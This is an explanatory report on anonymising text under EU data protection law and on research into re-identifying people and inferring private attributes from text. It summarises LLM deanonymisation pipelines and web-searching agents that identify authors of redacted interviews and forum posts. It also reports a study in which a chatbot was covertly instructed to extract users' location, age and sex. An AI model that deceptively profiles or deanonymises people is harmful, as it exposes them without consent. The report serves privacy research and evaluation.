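In the EDPB's salary example, a company publishes that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. According to an internal report, the company has six engineers, five of whom make up a product team that costs €480,000. Anyone with both figures can subtract to find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, although neither document gives an individual's pay.

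The third criterion is limited to specific and meaningful inferences because people can infer something about somebody from almost any fact. From "green is a popular colour", one could guess that a man named Connor likes green. The guess is specific because it concerns one identified person, but it isn't meaningful in the EDPB's sense because it relies on the population at large and not on anything collected from Connor. When the reasoning behind a conclusion is hard to trace, the draft's check is to run the same anonymisation process A on the original data D and on a copy D′ without Connor's records. The conclusion depends on his data if it follows only from A(D), but not if it follows equally well from A(D′). To be meaningful, a conclusion must also be liable to affect the person's rights or interests.

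Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further. When a record is unique, the organisation checks whether that uniqueness would let anyone single out the real person. When a record matches another source, the organisation combines the two and tests the result against the criteria again. If that source contains the person's name, the data are personal under the simplified approach, but the organisation can still use the contextual approach to assess whether anyone relevant is reasonably likely to have the source.

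Text B shows how the choice of approach can change the result. Suppose a hospital removes the island and the month, as Safe Harbor requires, and gives the remaining sentence to a research institute in another country. The sentence fails the first criterion because it describes the only female harbour pilot in her workplace. Under the simplified approach, the hospital should stop there, because her colleagues would know who she was. Under the contextual approach, the sentence might be anonymous for the institute if no colleague could see it and nothing else led to her. But female harbour pilots on small islands are rare enough that a local newspaper may have written about one, and a researcher might find the article online.

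The EDPB predicts that agentic AI will cut the time and cost of re-identifying people and of gathering scattered public information about them, and it names special-purpose AI agents among the techniques that organisations should consider. Because the identifiability test depends on the technology available, unchanged text can become personal data years after someone filtered it. The EDPB recommends checking again periodically.

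Most of the draft's worked examples involve structured data, such as tables, location tracks and survey scores, so developers who filter letters or chat logs must adapt the procedure themselves. According to the draft, re-identification works best on detailed records with many attributes per person, and few records are more detailed than a long conversation about someone's life. The draft also treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. If a company filters 100,000 conversations and one still identifies its author, the company must treat the whole collection as personal data unless it handles that conversation separately. Even the best detectors miss some names, so a filter alone will rarely make a collection of that size anonymous. The EDPB also tells organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while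 people in it remain identifiable.

The draft may still change. Its public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026).

### Training data and the model itself

On the same day, the board adopted a second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which covers text that companies collect from the web to train models. Under the draft, companies should use "syntax-based filtering mechanisms", such as regular expressions, during and after collection to remove personal data with a recognisable format, like social security and phone numbers. The developers of Apertus did essentially this with email addresses and bank account numbers.

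This is one of many measures in the draft. Before collecting anything, a company should consider synthetic data, define precisely what it needs, and leave out kinds of sites likely to hold sensitive information, such as social networks used mainly by minors. Afterwards, it should anonymise or pseudonymise what remains where feasible. These measures serve data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should process only the personal data they need. A company that takes them must still follow the rest of the GDPR. One of the EDPB's examples involves twenty years of forum and social media posts without any direct identifiers. The EDPB assumes the posts may contain the personal data of thousands or millions of people and expects the developer to publish information about the scraping.

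The draft acknowledges that a company may struggle to determine exactly what personal data it has scraped, and about whom, but says it remains accountable for complying. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) welcomes this acknowledgement but argues that the requirements don't always take account of the difficulty. The criticism has some force, because a regular expression finds only what the developer already knew to look for, so a company can't use it to learn how much other personal data it holds. But excusing companies from duties over data they haven't examined would reward them for not examining it.

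Another dispute is whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model contains none. A model stores numerical weights that reflect how tokens, often fragments of words, tend to occur together. In the authority's view, these weights hold no information about any particular person, so simply storing a model isn't processing personal data. People could still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they couldn't demand that a company correct or erase the model.

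The EDPB took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through ordinary queries, intentionally or not. The EDPB accepts filtering of the training data as part of the evidence, along with the results of the developer's own attacks on the model.

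The EDPB's position seems more consistent with the case law. The IP address in *Breyer* didn't contain anyone's name either, and the court asked whether someone could use it to identify the person. If a few prompts produce a private individual's address, it matters little that the model never stored the address as a line of text. But Hamburg's argument would be stronger for a model from which nobody could extract such details without unreasonable effort, and the EDPB's test allows for that possibility. California's legislature settled a similar question in 2024 with a statute specifying that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

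### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may yet change the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have added to Article 4(1) that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else can. It would also have specified that the information doesn't become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient can identify the person.

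The first part resembles *EDPS v SRB*. The second part conflicts with the EDPB's reading of the case law, under which data is personal for the sender too if it is likely to be transferred to someone who can identify people. The second part would have helped a company that removes names from chat logs and sells them to a data broker that is better able to identify people.

The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. In February 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, circulated a compromise text without the new definition.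 D9+ business federations (2026) from eleven countries objected that the deletion would undermine one of the package's most important simplifications.

The member states held to their position on 21 October 2026, when the Council agreed a negotiating mandate that keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. An earlier Council paper had proposed putting such rules in a new Article 29a. Critics of the Council's approach wanted the holder-relative test in the GDPR's binding text. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which examined the compromise in June, pointed out that recitals can influence interpretation but don't bind as articles do.

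Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS. In December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was divided. The current definition applies until the institutions agree.

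Another part of the Council's text may matter more to AI developers. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that a new Article 88bis would in effect make it lawful by default to use personal data "in the context of AI", because companies could presume a legitimate interest. The text refers to people's existing right to object, but noyb does not consider this a real addition. Noyb is a party to the dispute, and its reading is hostile. Still, the clause illustrates that legislators can change what companies may do with personal data without narrowing its definition.

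### Is identifiability the right boundary?

Some legal scholars have criticised the boundary because it relies on anonymisation for protection that anonymisation can't provide, and others because too much information counts as personal data under it.

In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), Paul Ohm argued that removing identifiers does not make data safe. He cited studies in which researchers had identified people by name in supposedly anonymous medical, search and film-rating data, and concluded that "data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both." He argued that adding each newly discovered identifier to the list of personally identifiable information (PII) would not help, because almost any detail can single somebody out when combined with the right outside information. Ohm wanted legislators to stop relying on PII and to weigh the risks of each kind of data use, including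 the amount of data, who receives it and what motive they might have to misuse it.

Jane Yakowitz (2011) replied in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* that demonstrations by researchers provide little evidence about the risk in practice. She found few signs that anyone had maliciously re-identified people in public research data, while research using the data had obvious benefits. This is a reasonable objection to banning data releases, but the lack of known attacks is weak reassurance because victims may never learn how someone found them. AI systems also make searching easier, so evidence from 2011 is a poor guide. In any case, Ohm's criticism applies most strongly to fixed lists, since the EU test already considers outside information and doesn't require perfect anonymity.

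In *The Law of Everything*, Nadezhda Purtova (2018) worried about the breadth of the EU test. Her main example was a project in Eindhoven that put sensors in a street full of bars to predict and prevent trouble. The system also recorded the weather, because it might affect how people behave. Purtova argued that even weather data could be personal data there, since it was used to assess and influence the people in the street. In her view, as analytics improve, nearly all information could come to relate to an identifiable person. The GDPR's demanding rules would then apply to nearly everything, and organisations and regulators couldn't keep up.

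One reply is that the test has limits, which recent law has made clearer. After *EDPS v SRB*, data that are personal for one organisation needn't be personal for every recipient, and the EDPB's requirement that an inference be meaningful keeps facts like the popularity of green outside the GDPR. Many of the GDPR's duties also grow with the risk, so a company with a harmless dataset has less to do than a hospital. These replies are weaker for free text, because a large collection of conversations contains details about so many people that some of them will nearly always be identifiable. A company can't easily separate those people's details from the rest, so the GDPR already comes fairly close to covering everything in chatbot logs.

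In *The PII Problem*, Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove (2011) agreed with Ohm that fixed lists fail, but argued that privacy law needs some boundary, or it would have to regulate all information. They proposed keeping the category of personally identifiable information and scaling the protections to the risk of identification. Information about a person who is identified, or substantially likely to be, would get the full set of protections. Where identification is possible but not very probable, companies would still have to keep the information secure and be open about their practices, but they wouldn't have to offer each person access and correction, which could require them to work out who everyone is. Information with only a remote risk of identification would fall outside the law.

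A graded rule like this suits filtered text, because masking names lowers the chance of identification even when it can't eliminate it. A company would have some legal reason to run an imperfect filter, but couldn't use it to escape the law altogether. The probability of identification is hard to estimate, because that takes evidence about who might read the text and what they know, which a detector's recall doesn't provide.

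The scale also measures only how likely identification is, not how much it would matter. Texts A and B would both rank at the top, because the courier knows whose parcel it is and the employer knows which pilot had chemotherapy. The GDPR distinguishes them through other provisions, such as restrictions on health data and the requirement that each use have a lawful basis. Solove himself has since argued for basing regulation on harm and risk.

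A dataset can also affect people who were never identifiable in it. In another of the EDPB's examples, a bank finds in an anonymised dataset of old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. It then marks a new applicant with those attributes as a high risk, though she was never in the dataset. The bank's conclusion about her is personal data, but the dataset can still count as anonymous.

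## Re-identification: finding the person after the names are gone

Whether a text is legally anonymous depends largely on whether somebody could realistically work out who it is about. Researchers have tested this for more than 25 years by trying to identify people, first from tables of medical and census data and more recently from forum posts, interviews and emails.

The anonymity set of a person in a text is the group of people who fit everything a reader knows about that person. If five people fit, a reader who guesses at random has a one-in-five chance of being right. A person is unique if nobody else fits. Linkage, which the EDPB's anonymity test also covers, means connecting two records about the same person.

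### How few details it takes

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census figures to estimate that 87 percent of Americans probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. A rough calculation gives about the same answer.

In 1990 the United States had 248 million people and 29,343 ZIP codes. Eighty years of birthdays give 29,200 dates, and there are two sexes, so the number of possible combinations is 29,343 × 29,200 × 2, or about 1.71 billion. That is an average of 0.145 people per combination. If each person were equally likely to have any combination, the probability that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be about e^−0.145, or 0.865. Roughly 87 percent of people would therefore have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex.

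The close agreement with Sweeney's figure is partly luck, because people aren't spread evenly. One ZIP code in Massachusetts had 65,001 residents, more than seven times the national average. Sweeney allowed for this by splitting each ZIP code's population into age groups. She counted everyone in a group as probably unique if the group had no more people than possible combinations of birth date and sex, and nobody as unique if it had more. For ages 19 to 24, the limit was 365 × 6 × 2, or 4,380 people. This rule overstates uniqueness in groups just below the limit. If 4,380 people were assigned at random to the 4,380 combinations, only about 37 percent of them would have a combination no one else shared.

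*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) estimates how many people can be singled out by sex, ZIP code and full date of birth, using counts of people by sex and year of age in each ZIP code. If n people in a ZIP code have the same sex and birth year, and births are spread evenly over the year, the chance that none of the others shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)^(n−1). That is 76 percent for 100 people and 33 percent for 400. Golle found that these three details were unique to 61 percent of the US population in 1990 and 63 percent in 2000.

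Golle had too little detail about Sweeney's method to be sure why their figures differ, but Sweeney's counting rule may explain part of the gap. Golle's figure is probably the better estimate because it doesn't treat everyone in an age group alike. Even by that estimate, three ordinary details single out most Americans.

Far fewer people can be singled out when the details are less exact. Golle found that only 4.2 percent of people were unique when the month and year of birth replaced the full date, and 0.2 percent when only the year was used. With the year alone, the median person under 50 was in an anonymity set of 200. This is a good argument for the rule in US health law that a de-identified record may keep only the year of a patient's birth.

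The size of the place matters as much as the date. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), 44 percent of Americans are the only person of their sex and age in years in their census block, a small area that is often a single city block. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the share is over 95 percent.

Text B, the message about the harbour pilot's chemotherapy, combines a small island with a rare job. Together with her sex, these details leave an anonymity set of one. If a filter masks the island, a stranger has to consider every woman who pilots ships on a small island, but her employer can still identify her. The size of the anonymity set can therefore vary greatly between readers of the same text. The mention of chemotherapy hardly helps anyone identify her, but an employer who recognises her learns that she is having it.

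### From a unique record to a name

To put a name to a unique record, someone needs a second source that contains the name. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Many states were releasing hospital records that had no names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could match them.

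Re-identification works less often than the figures for uniqueness suggest. *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name (A Re-identification Experiment)* (2013) describes a test on volunteers who had posted their genetic and medical information online. Of 1,130 public profiles, 579 gave a birth date, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney and her team compared these with public records and voter data covering an estimated 72 percent of registered voters. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that they named 241 of the 579, or 42 percent. The project confirmed that 97 percent of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Many of the other volunteers were probably unique too, but the team's sources didn't include them or gave more than one name.

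A match can also be wrong. A released dataset usually covers only part of the population, so someone outside it may have the same details as a person in it. Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye (2019) built a statistical model to estimate the chance that a match is correct. For ZIP code, sex and date of birth in the US, that chance averaged 81 percent, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in *Your Data Were ‘Anonymized’?* (2019). This may be higher than Golle's 63 percent because an attacker still has an even chance of picking the right person when two people share those details.

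Film ratings, like demographic details, can identify people, as Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008. Netflix had published its customers' ratings without their names, and they matched some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared lists of ratings, gave more weight to obscure films than to popular ones, and accepted a match only if the best candidate scored clearly higher than the next. No identifier detector would mark a film rating, and no single rating identifies anybody, but a few unusual ones together can act as a quasi-identifier.

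### Matching free text

The Netflix attack needed structured data, with a film and a score in every row. People who wrote under a pseudonym on a forum had some protection because their posts lacked this structure and would have taken an investigator hours to read. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models remove that protection. They split the work into four stages.

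1. Extract: a model summarises what someone's posts reveal about them, such as their jobs, interests and places they have lived.
2. Search: software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the closest candidates from a large collection.
3. Reason: a model compares the candidates on this shortlist in detail and picks the best one, or none.
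4. Calibrate: a model scores its confidence in each match, so that an attacker can keep only the most certain ones.

In the main test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They knew the correct matches because these users had linked to LinkedIn from their forum accounts. Before the test, the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. At 99 percent precision, a version of the Netflix attack adapted to professional details had a recall of 0.1 percent, meaning it correctly matched that share of the 987 profiles. The new method's recall was 45.1 percent, but only 4.4 percent without the detailed comparison of the shortlist, so most of the gain came from the stage that most resembles a human investigator's work.

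Increasing the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 gave people only modest protection, lowering recall from 68 percent to 55 percent at 90 percent precision. How much a person had written mattered more. In a separate test on film discussions, the researchers divided each Reddit user's posts between two groups of forums and tried to match the halves. At the same precision, they matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

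Lermen and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they gave an AI agent a description of a person and let it search the web. They tested this on 338 Hacker News users whose identities they knew, again after removing direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 percent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, a precision of 90 percent. In nearly all the other cases it named nobody. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

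The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and probably writes more freely about work and home than someone who is. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. The recall figures are therefore likely too high for people who guard their anonymity.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other settings better than recall does. Even so, precision will fall if many of the people an attacker looks for aren't in the collection at all. They give a formula for this:

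precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people sought who have a match in the collection. Among those people, T is the share the attack matches correctly, and W is the share it matches to the wrong person. Among people without a match, F is the share for whom the attack names someone anyway. Suppose T is 50 percent, W is 2 percent and F is 1 percent. If everyone sought has a match, precision is 96 percent. If only one in a hundred does, precision drops to 33 percent, which means about two out of three of the attack's matches are wrong.

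An attacker can accept only the most confident matches. The researchers tested this on Reddit users by splitting each user's comment history into two parts, a year apart. They calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a version of the attack without their best calibration method could find about 9 percent of the users who had one, at 90 percent precision. That share is small, but people can't easily tell in advance whether they are in it.

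### Redacted interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. The participants included 125 scientists, whose publications Li (2026) looked for in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. Interviewees had described recent projects at length, and a research project is often an excellent quasi-identifier because few people have worked on it.

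Twenty-four of the scientists' interviews mentioned published work. Li used language models with web search to link six of these to particular publications, and checked each match by hand. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have one author and so identify the interviewee. A paper with several authors only narrows the candidates to those people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

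Lermen and colleagues later ran their web agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified nine correctly. It also named two people whose careers contradicted the interviews, and it refused or gave up on the other 22. Only Anthropic or the participants could confirm the nine identifications or Li's six, so neither count is certain.

Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw interviews, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That answers part of the criticism, but Li points out that the interviewer told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, and some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills.

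The figures of six of 24 and nine of 33 cover only the interviews that looked most promising. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts. It found 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, with a higher rate among scientists than among the other participants. The risk was fairly low for a typical participant but much higher for scientists with a distinctive project.

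Because nobody could confirm these matches, Wen and Li of Northeastern University then built a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had identified themselves in question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to invent an interview with each person, and the researchers checked the interviews and removed direct identifiers. People asked to tell the invented interviews from real Anthropic interviews did no better than chance.

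They gave the interviews to a range of models and asked each to name the interviewee, usually allowing up to ten web searches. The five best set-ups each correctly named between 47 and 48 percent of the interviewees. Two of the five used models with downloadable weights, which anyone with enough computing power can run without a provider watching for misuse. Finding the right page was the hard part, since the models identified the person in 91 percent of cases once the name appeared in the search results.

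Without web search, three of the models still named between 15 and 28 percent of the interviewees, using what they had learned in training. They would be able to do this even if every page about a person disappeared from the web.

Identification rates varied by profession. The average model identified 51 percent of professors with high confidence, but 6 percent of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, field and publications together point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

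To test masking, the researchers ran Presidio, the open-source detector, on 143 of the interviews. Average accuracy across twelve set-ups fell from 75 to 62 percent, and at least one model still named the interviewee in 85 percent of cases. The 85 percent is a share of people already known to be findable, because each person in this sample had been identified by at least one model before masking. The researchers had also removed the direct identifiers earlier, so Presidio had little to do and changed only 0.42 percent of the characters. The remaining text was mostly ordinary phrasing, such as a description of someone's role, a project and the years they spent on it.

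The 822 people also do not represent the public. They include 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives, and all of them had publicised themselves online. Wen and Li say their results do not estimate the risk to people in general. The results do show that a detector can remove nearly every name from a text without making a well-documented person hard to find.

### A case where masking worked

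The strongest evidence for identifier detection comes from Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*. They combined thirteen detectors and masked anything that at least one of them marked. They tested this on 400 German hospital discharge letters, 1,268 European court judgments, 5,994 news items and other documents, and 58,636 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. In one version of each text, they replaced each detected identifier with the same realistic substitute every time it appeared. In another, they used plain labels such as PERSON.

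The emails gave the clearest result because the same people appear in many of them. For each person, the researchers built a profile of the words that often appear around mentions of them. The attack then took a mention from another email and ranked 3,697 people by how well their profiles fitted it. On the original emails, it ranked the right person first 72 percent of the time. After masking, that fell to 0.93 percent, or 3.94 percent if the attacker could first train on examples with known answers. Guessing would succeed 0.03 percent of the time, so masking removed nearly all of the clues this attack relied on, though some remained.

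The researchers also tried frequency matching. If a substitute name appears as often as "Smith" would, an attacker might guess that it stands for Smith. With a public list of name frequencies, the attack recovered nobody in any of the four collections. The only names it got right were ones the detectors had missed and left in the text. Even with the real name counts from each collection, which an outsider wouldn't have, it recovered at most one person per collection.

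Weaker detection led to more leakage. When the researchers masked only what at least two detectors had marked, recall for people's names in the emails fell from 99 to 83 percent, names left readable rose from 152 to 1,816, and the simpler linkage attack succeeded five times as often. When they required every detector to agree, recall fell to 4 percent and the attack succeeded a quarter of the time. Maier (2026), in a blog post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, concludes that organisations should focus on finding more identifiers rather than on cleverer replacements, which the evidence for names supports well.

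Using thirteen detectors together produces many false alarms. In the emails, they masked about 38 percent of the words that weren't identifiers, and in the discharge letters, 13 percent. The letters are a weaker test of privacy than the emails because the researchers had inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified, and the linkage attack succeeded less than 3 percent of the time even before masking.

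In a final test, Maier and colleagues gave a language model one masked mention of a person and ten candidate names, and asked it to rank the names. Random guessing would rank the correct name first 10 percent of the time.

| Documents | Realistic substitutes | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| News and other genres | 29.0% | 63.0% |
| Hospital letters | 8.5% | 12.0% |

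On the original court judgments, the model was right 99.5 percent of the time, so both kinds of masking helped a lot. The difference between them probably comes from memorization. News stories and court judgments are public and may have been in the model's training data. The model can still produce the real name when a plain label replaces it, but a false name makes that less likely. Hospital letters are not public, and the model stayed near chance on them with both kinds of masking.

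However, realistic substitutes can lose their advantage if an attacker suspects the names are false. The attacker can replace each name with PERSON, which reproduced the labelled version exactly in the court judgments and the news collection. When the researchers told the model that the names were false, its score on the court judgments rose from 11.0 to 16.5 percent.

### Why the results differ

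Maier and colleagues' attack on masked emails failed about 99 percent of the time, while Wen and Li's best models named nearly half of their interviewees. Both results can be right, because the attackers had different tasks and different information.

| Study | Text | What the attacker could use | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, web agent | summaries of forum histories | web search | naming the person |
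| Wen and Li | interviews about one person's work | web search and the model's memory | naming the person |
| Maier and colleagues, linkage attack | office emails | other emails that mention the same people | picking the right person from 3,697 |

How easily a person can be re-identified depends a good deal on the type of document. In an interview, one person describes their own career for several pages, and almost every answer can shrink the anonymity set. An office email may mention a colleague once, in a sentence about a meeting. Once the name is removed, the email may contain nothing else that distinguishes that colleague from another.

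Web access matters too, and neither test had it. The linkage attack on the emails compared patterns of words, so it could not have found a press release about an unusual project mentioned in a masked email. The ranking test used a language model, which could draw on information retained from training, but the model had to choose from ten names. Maier and colleagues note that this represents an attacker who already has a shortlist.

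Linking records is also different from naming a person. An attacker who finds that two pseudonymous accounts belong to the same user may still not know who that user is, but once one account is tied to a name, so is everything in the other. A reader might therefore still be able to name someone from a single revealing message when the linkage score is low, because the score averages over tens of thousands of routine messages.

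The effect of the attacker's knowledge is clearest in an experiment that kept the documents the same. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) masked personal details that people had marked by hand in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, then had a small language model try to restore them with the help of a document collection. Their best method restored the exact text of 15 percent of the masked passages when the collection held court summaries, legal reports and other general material, and 57 percent when it also held the original judgments. For direct identifiers such as names, the figures were 7 and 82 percent.

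A colleague, a relative or an opposing lawyer often knows most of what a masked document says. Such readers are close to what the researchers call a worst case, an attacker who already has the original documents. Organisations that publish masked text can't find out what all these readers know, so a test against a stranger is likely to understate the risk they pose.

None of these studies tested a searching agent on text masked by thirteen detectors. The agent would probably do much worse than it did on text masked by Presidio, because a filter that broad also removes employers, places and many ordinary words. It could still use any descriptions of people's projects that the detectors left in. Researchers who wanted the interviews for the project descriptions might also find too many of them missing.

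## Attribute inference: learning what the text does not say

A reader can learn private facts about someone without identifying them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a short post about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games opening ceremony after school. The wording suggests the Gulf, and the Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha. If the writer was 12 to 17 in 2010, they are about 28 to 33 in 2026. The post contains no name, phone number or street address, but it reveals roughly where the writer lives and how old they are.

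Attribute inference means deducing a fact about a person that the text does not state, whereas re-identification means working out who the person is. Attribute inference can help with re-identification, and Lermen and colleagues built the profiles for their web agent from both stated and inferred facts. Text B, the message about the harbour pilot, allows both, because an employer who recognises her will probably also conclude from the chemotherapy that she has cancer.

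Attribute inference also differs from memorisation because the model works from text someone has just given it, helped by general knowledge such as where the Industrial Area is. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Memorization* that memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, while a model can draw inferences from any text. Removing someone's details from a training set therefore doesn't stop a model from profiling them later from their posts. Researchers have paid much less attention to inference than to memorisation, and *Position* (2025) puts inference's share of published work at 5.8 percent.

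### Guessing facts about Reddit users

Staab and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, ran the first comprehensive test of how well language models do this. They used 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. Two people from the team read the comments and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They rated how certain they were of each answer and how hard it was to infer. The team kept the 1,066 answers with a certainty of at least 3 out of 5, then asked nine language models to guess the same facts.

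GPT-4, the best of the nine models, got 85.5 percent of attributes right with its first guess and 95.2 percent within three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and place of birth (92.7 percent), and worst on education (67.8 percent) and income (62.5 percent). Small clues were often enough. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

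GPT-4 and the two readers differed more in cost than in skill. The readers needed about 112 hours, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour, or more than $4 per profile. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or about 4 cents per profile.

The test counted a model's answer as right if it matched the researchers' answer, since nobody asked the Reddit users. Unlike the models, the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine, but they may still have been wrong about some people. Of the 1,184 answers the researchers originally recorded, 311 had the lowest difficulty rating, which is for facts that the writer more or less states, so about a quarter of the test measured reading more than deduction.

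Staab and colleagues then repeated the test on comments masked with a commercial Microsoft tool, which was set to remove places, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and even words like "husband". GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 percent. The tool removed every place name it could find, but it left in slang, local customs and other context that suggested the city. Across the five attributes that the tool covered, masking worked best on the easiest facts, where accuracy fell from 85.0 to 43.9 percent. At the middle level of difficulty, it fell only from 77.9 to 64.2 percent.

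A chatbot could also steer a conversation to collect such clues. Staab and colleagues simulated this by giving one copy of GPT-4 a friendly public role and a secret instruction to learn where the user lived, their age and their sex. Another copy played users who were instructed not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2 percent of the time. Its score for sex was 67.9 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Its score of 60.3 percent for location is more worrying because there are many possible answers.

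### Newer tests, and photographs

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On invented user histories covering the same eight attributes, the three were right 86.7 to 88.7 percent of the time. The highest score came from the simplest method, which gives the model the posts and asks for a profile, as Staab and colleagues did.

Khan and colleagues also tested inference on 208 real Reddit users who had given their age and sex in the tags beside their usernames. These tags are better evidence of age and sex than the researchers' own judgement. After they filtered out comments that disclosed the answers directly, the simplest method still got 92.1 percent of ages and sexes right. Current models can probably do at least as well, since GPT-4o is no longer among the strongest.

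Khan and colleagues' own method was slightly less accurate, but it records which posts led to each conclusion. In the real histories, it typically cited about 3 percent of a user's posts. From those posts alone, GPT-4o inferred the right answer 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random posts by the same user. Much of the risk therefore comes from a few posts, and a user who could identify them might reduce it a good deal by editing them.

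Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can also infer people's location, demographics, lifestyle and social status from ordinary photographs, and can build a more detailed profile from several photographs together, according to *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026). *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model was far more accurate than non-experts at working out where 50 highly personal selfies from the internet were taken. A filter that only reads text can mask a selfie's caption but can't remove location clues in the image, such as the street behind the person.

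Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* that models sometimes name a more precise location than is appropriate for what a picture shows. The researchers could read the appropriate level of detail from the model's internal activity before it answered, even when the answer then revealed too much.

### SPIA: what masking leaves for each person

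The Reddit tests profile one author at a time, but many documents mention several people. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPIA (Subject-level PII Inference Assessment), a benchmark that measures what a reader can still infer about every person in a document after masking. It covers 675 documents, 1,712 people and 7,040 facts about them. The documents are 144 European Court of Human Rights judgments, averaging about 3,900 characters and four people each, and 531 synthetic online posts, averaging 260 characters and two people each.

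The facts fall into 15 categories. Five have fixed formats: ID, driving licence, passport and phone numbers, and email addresses. The other ten are name, sex, age, location, nationality, education, relationship status, occupation, affiliation and position. Many of the facts appear explicitly in the original text, so the benchmark tests whether masking hides stated facts as well as implied ones.

Oh and colleagues masked the judgments and 151 of the posts, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker. It first listed the people in each masked document and then inferred facts about each one. A correct fact scored 1, a less precise one (such as "California" for "Los Angeles") scored 0.5, and a wrong or missing one scored 0. The researchers combined these scores into two rates:

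collective protection rate = 1 − ΣAᵢ / ΣOᵢ

individual protection rate = (1/N) × Σ(1 − Aᵢ / Oᵢ)

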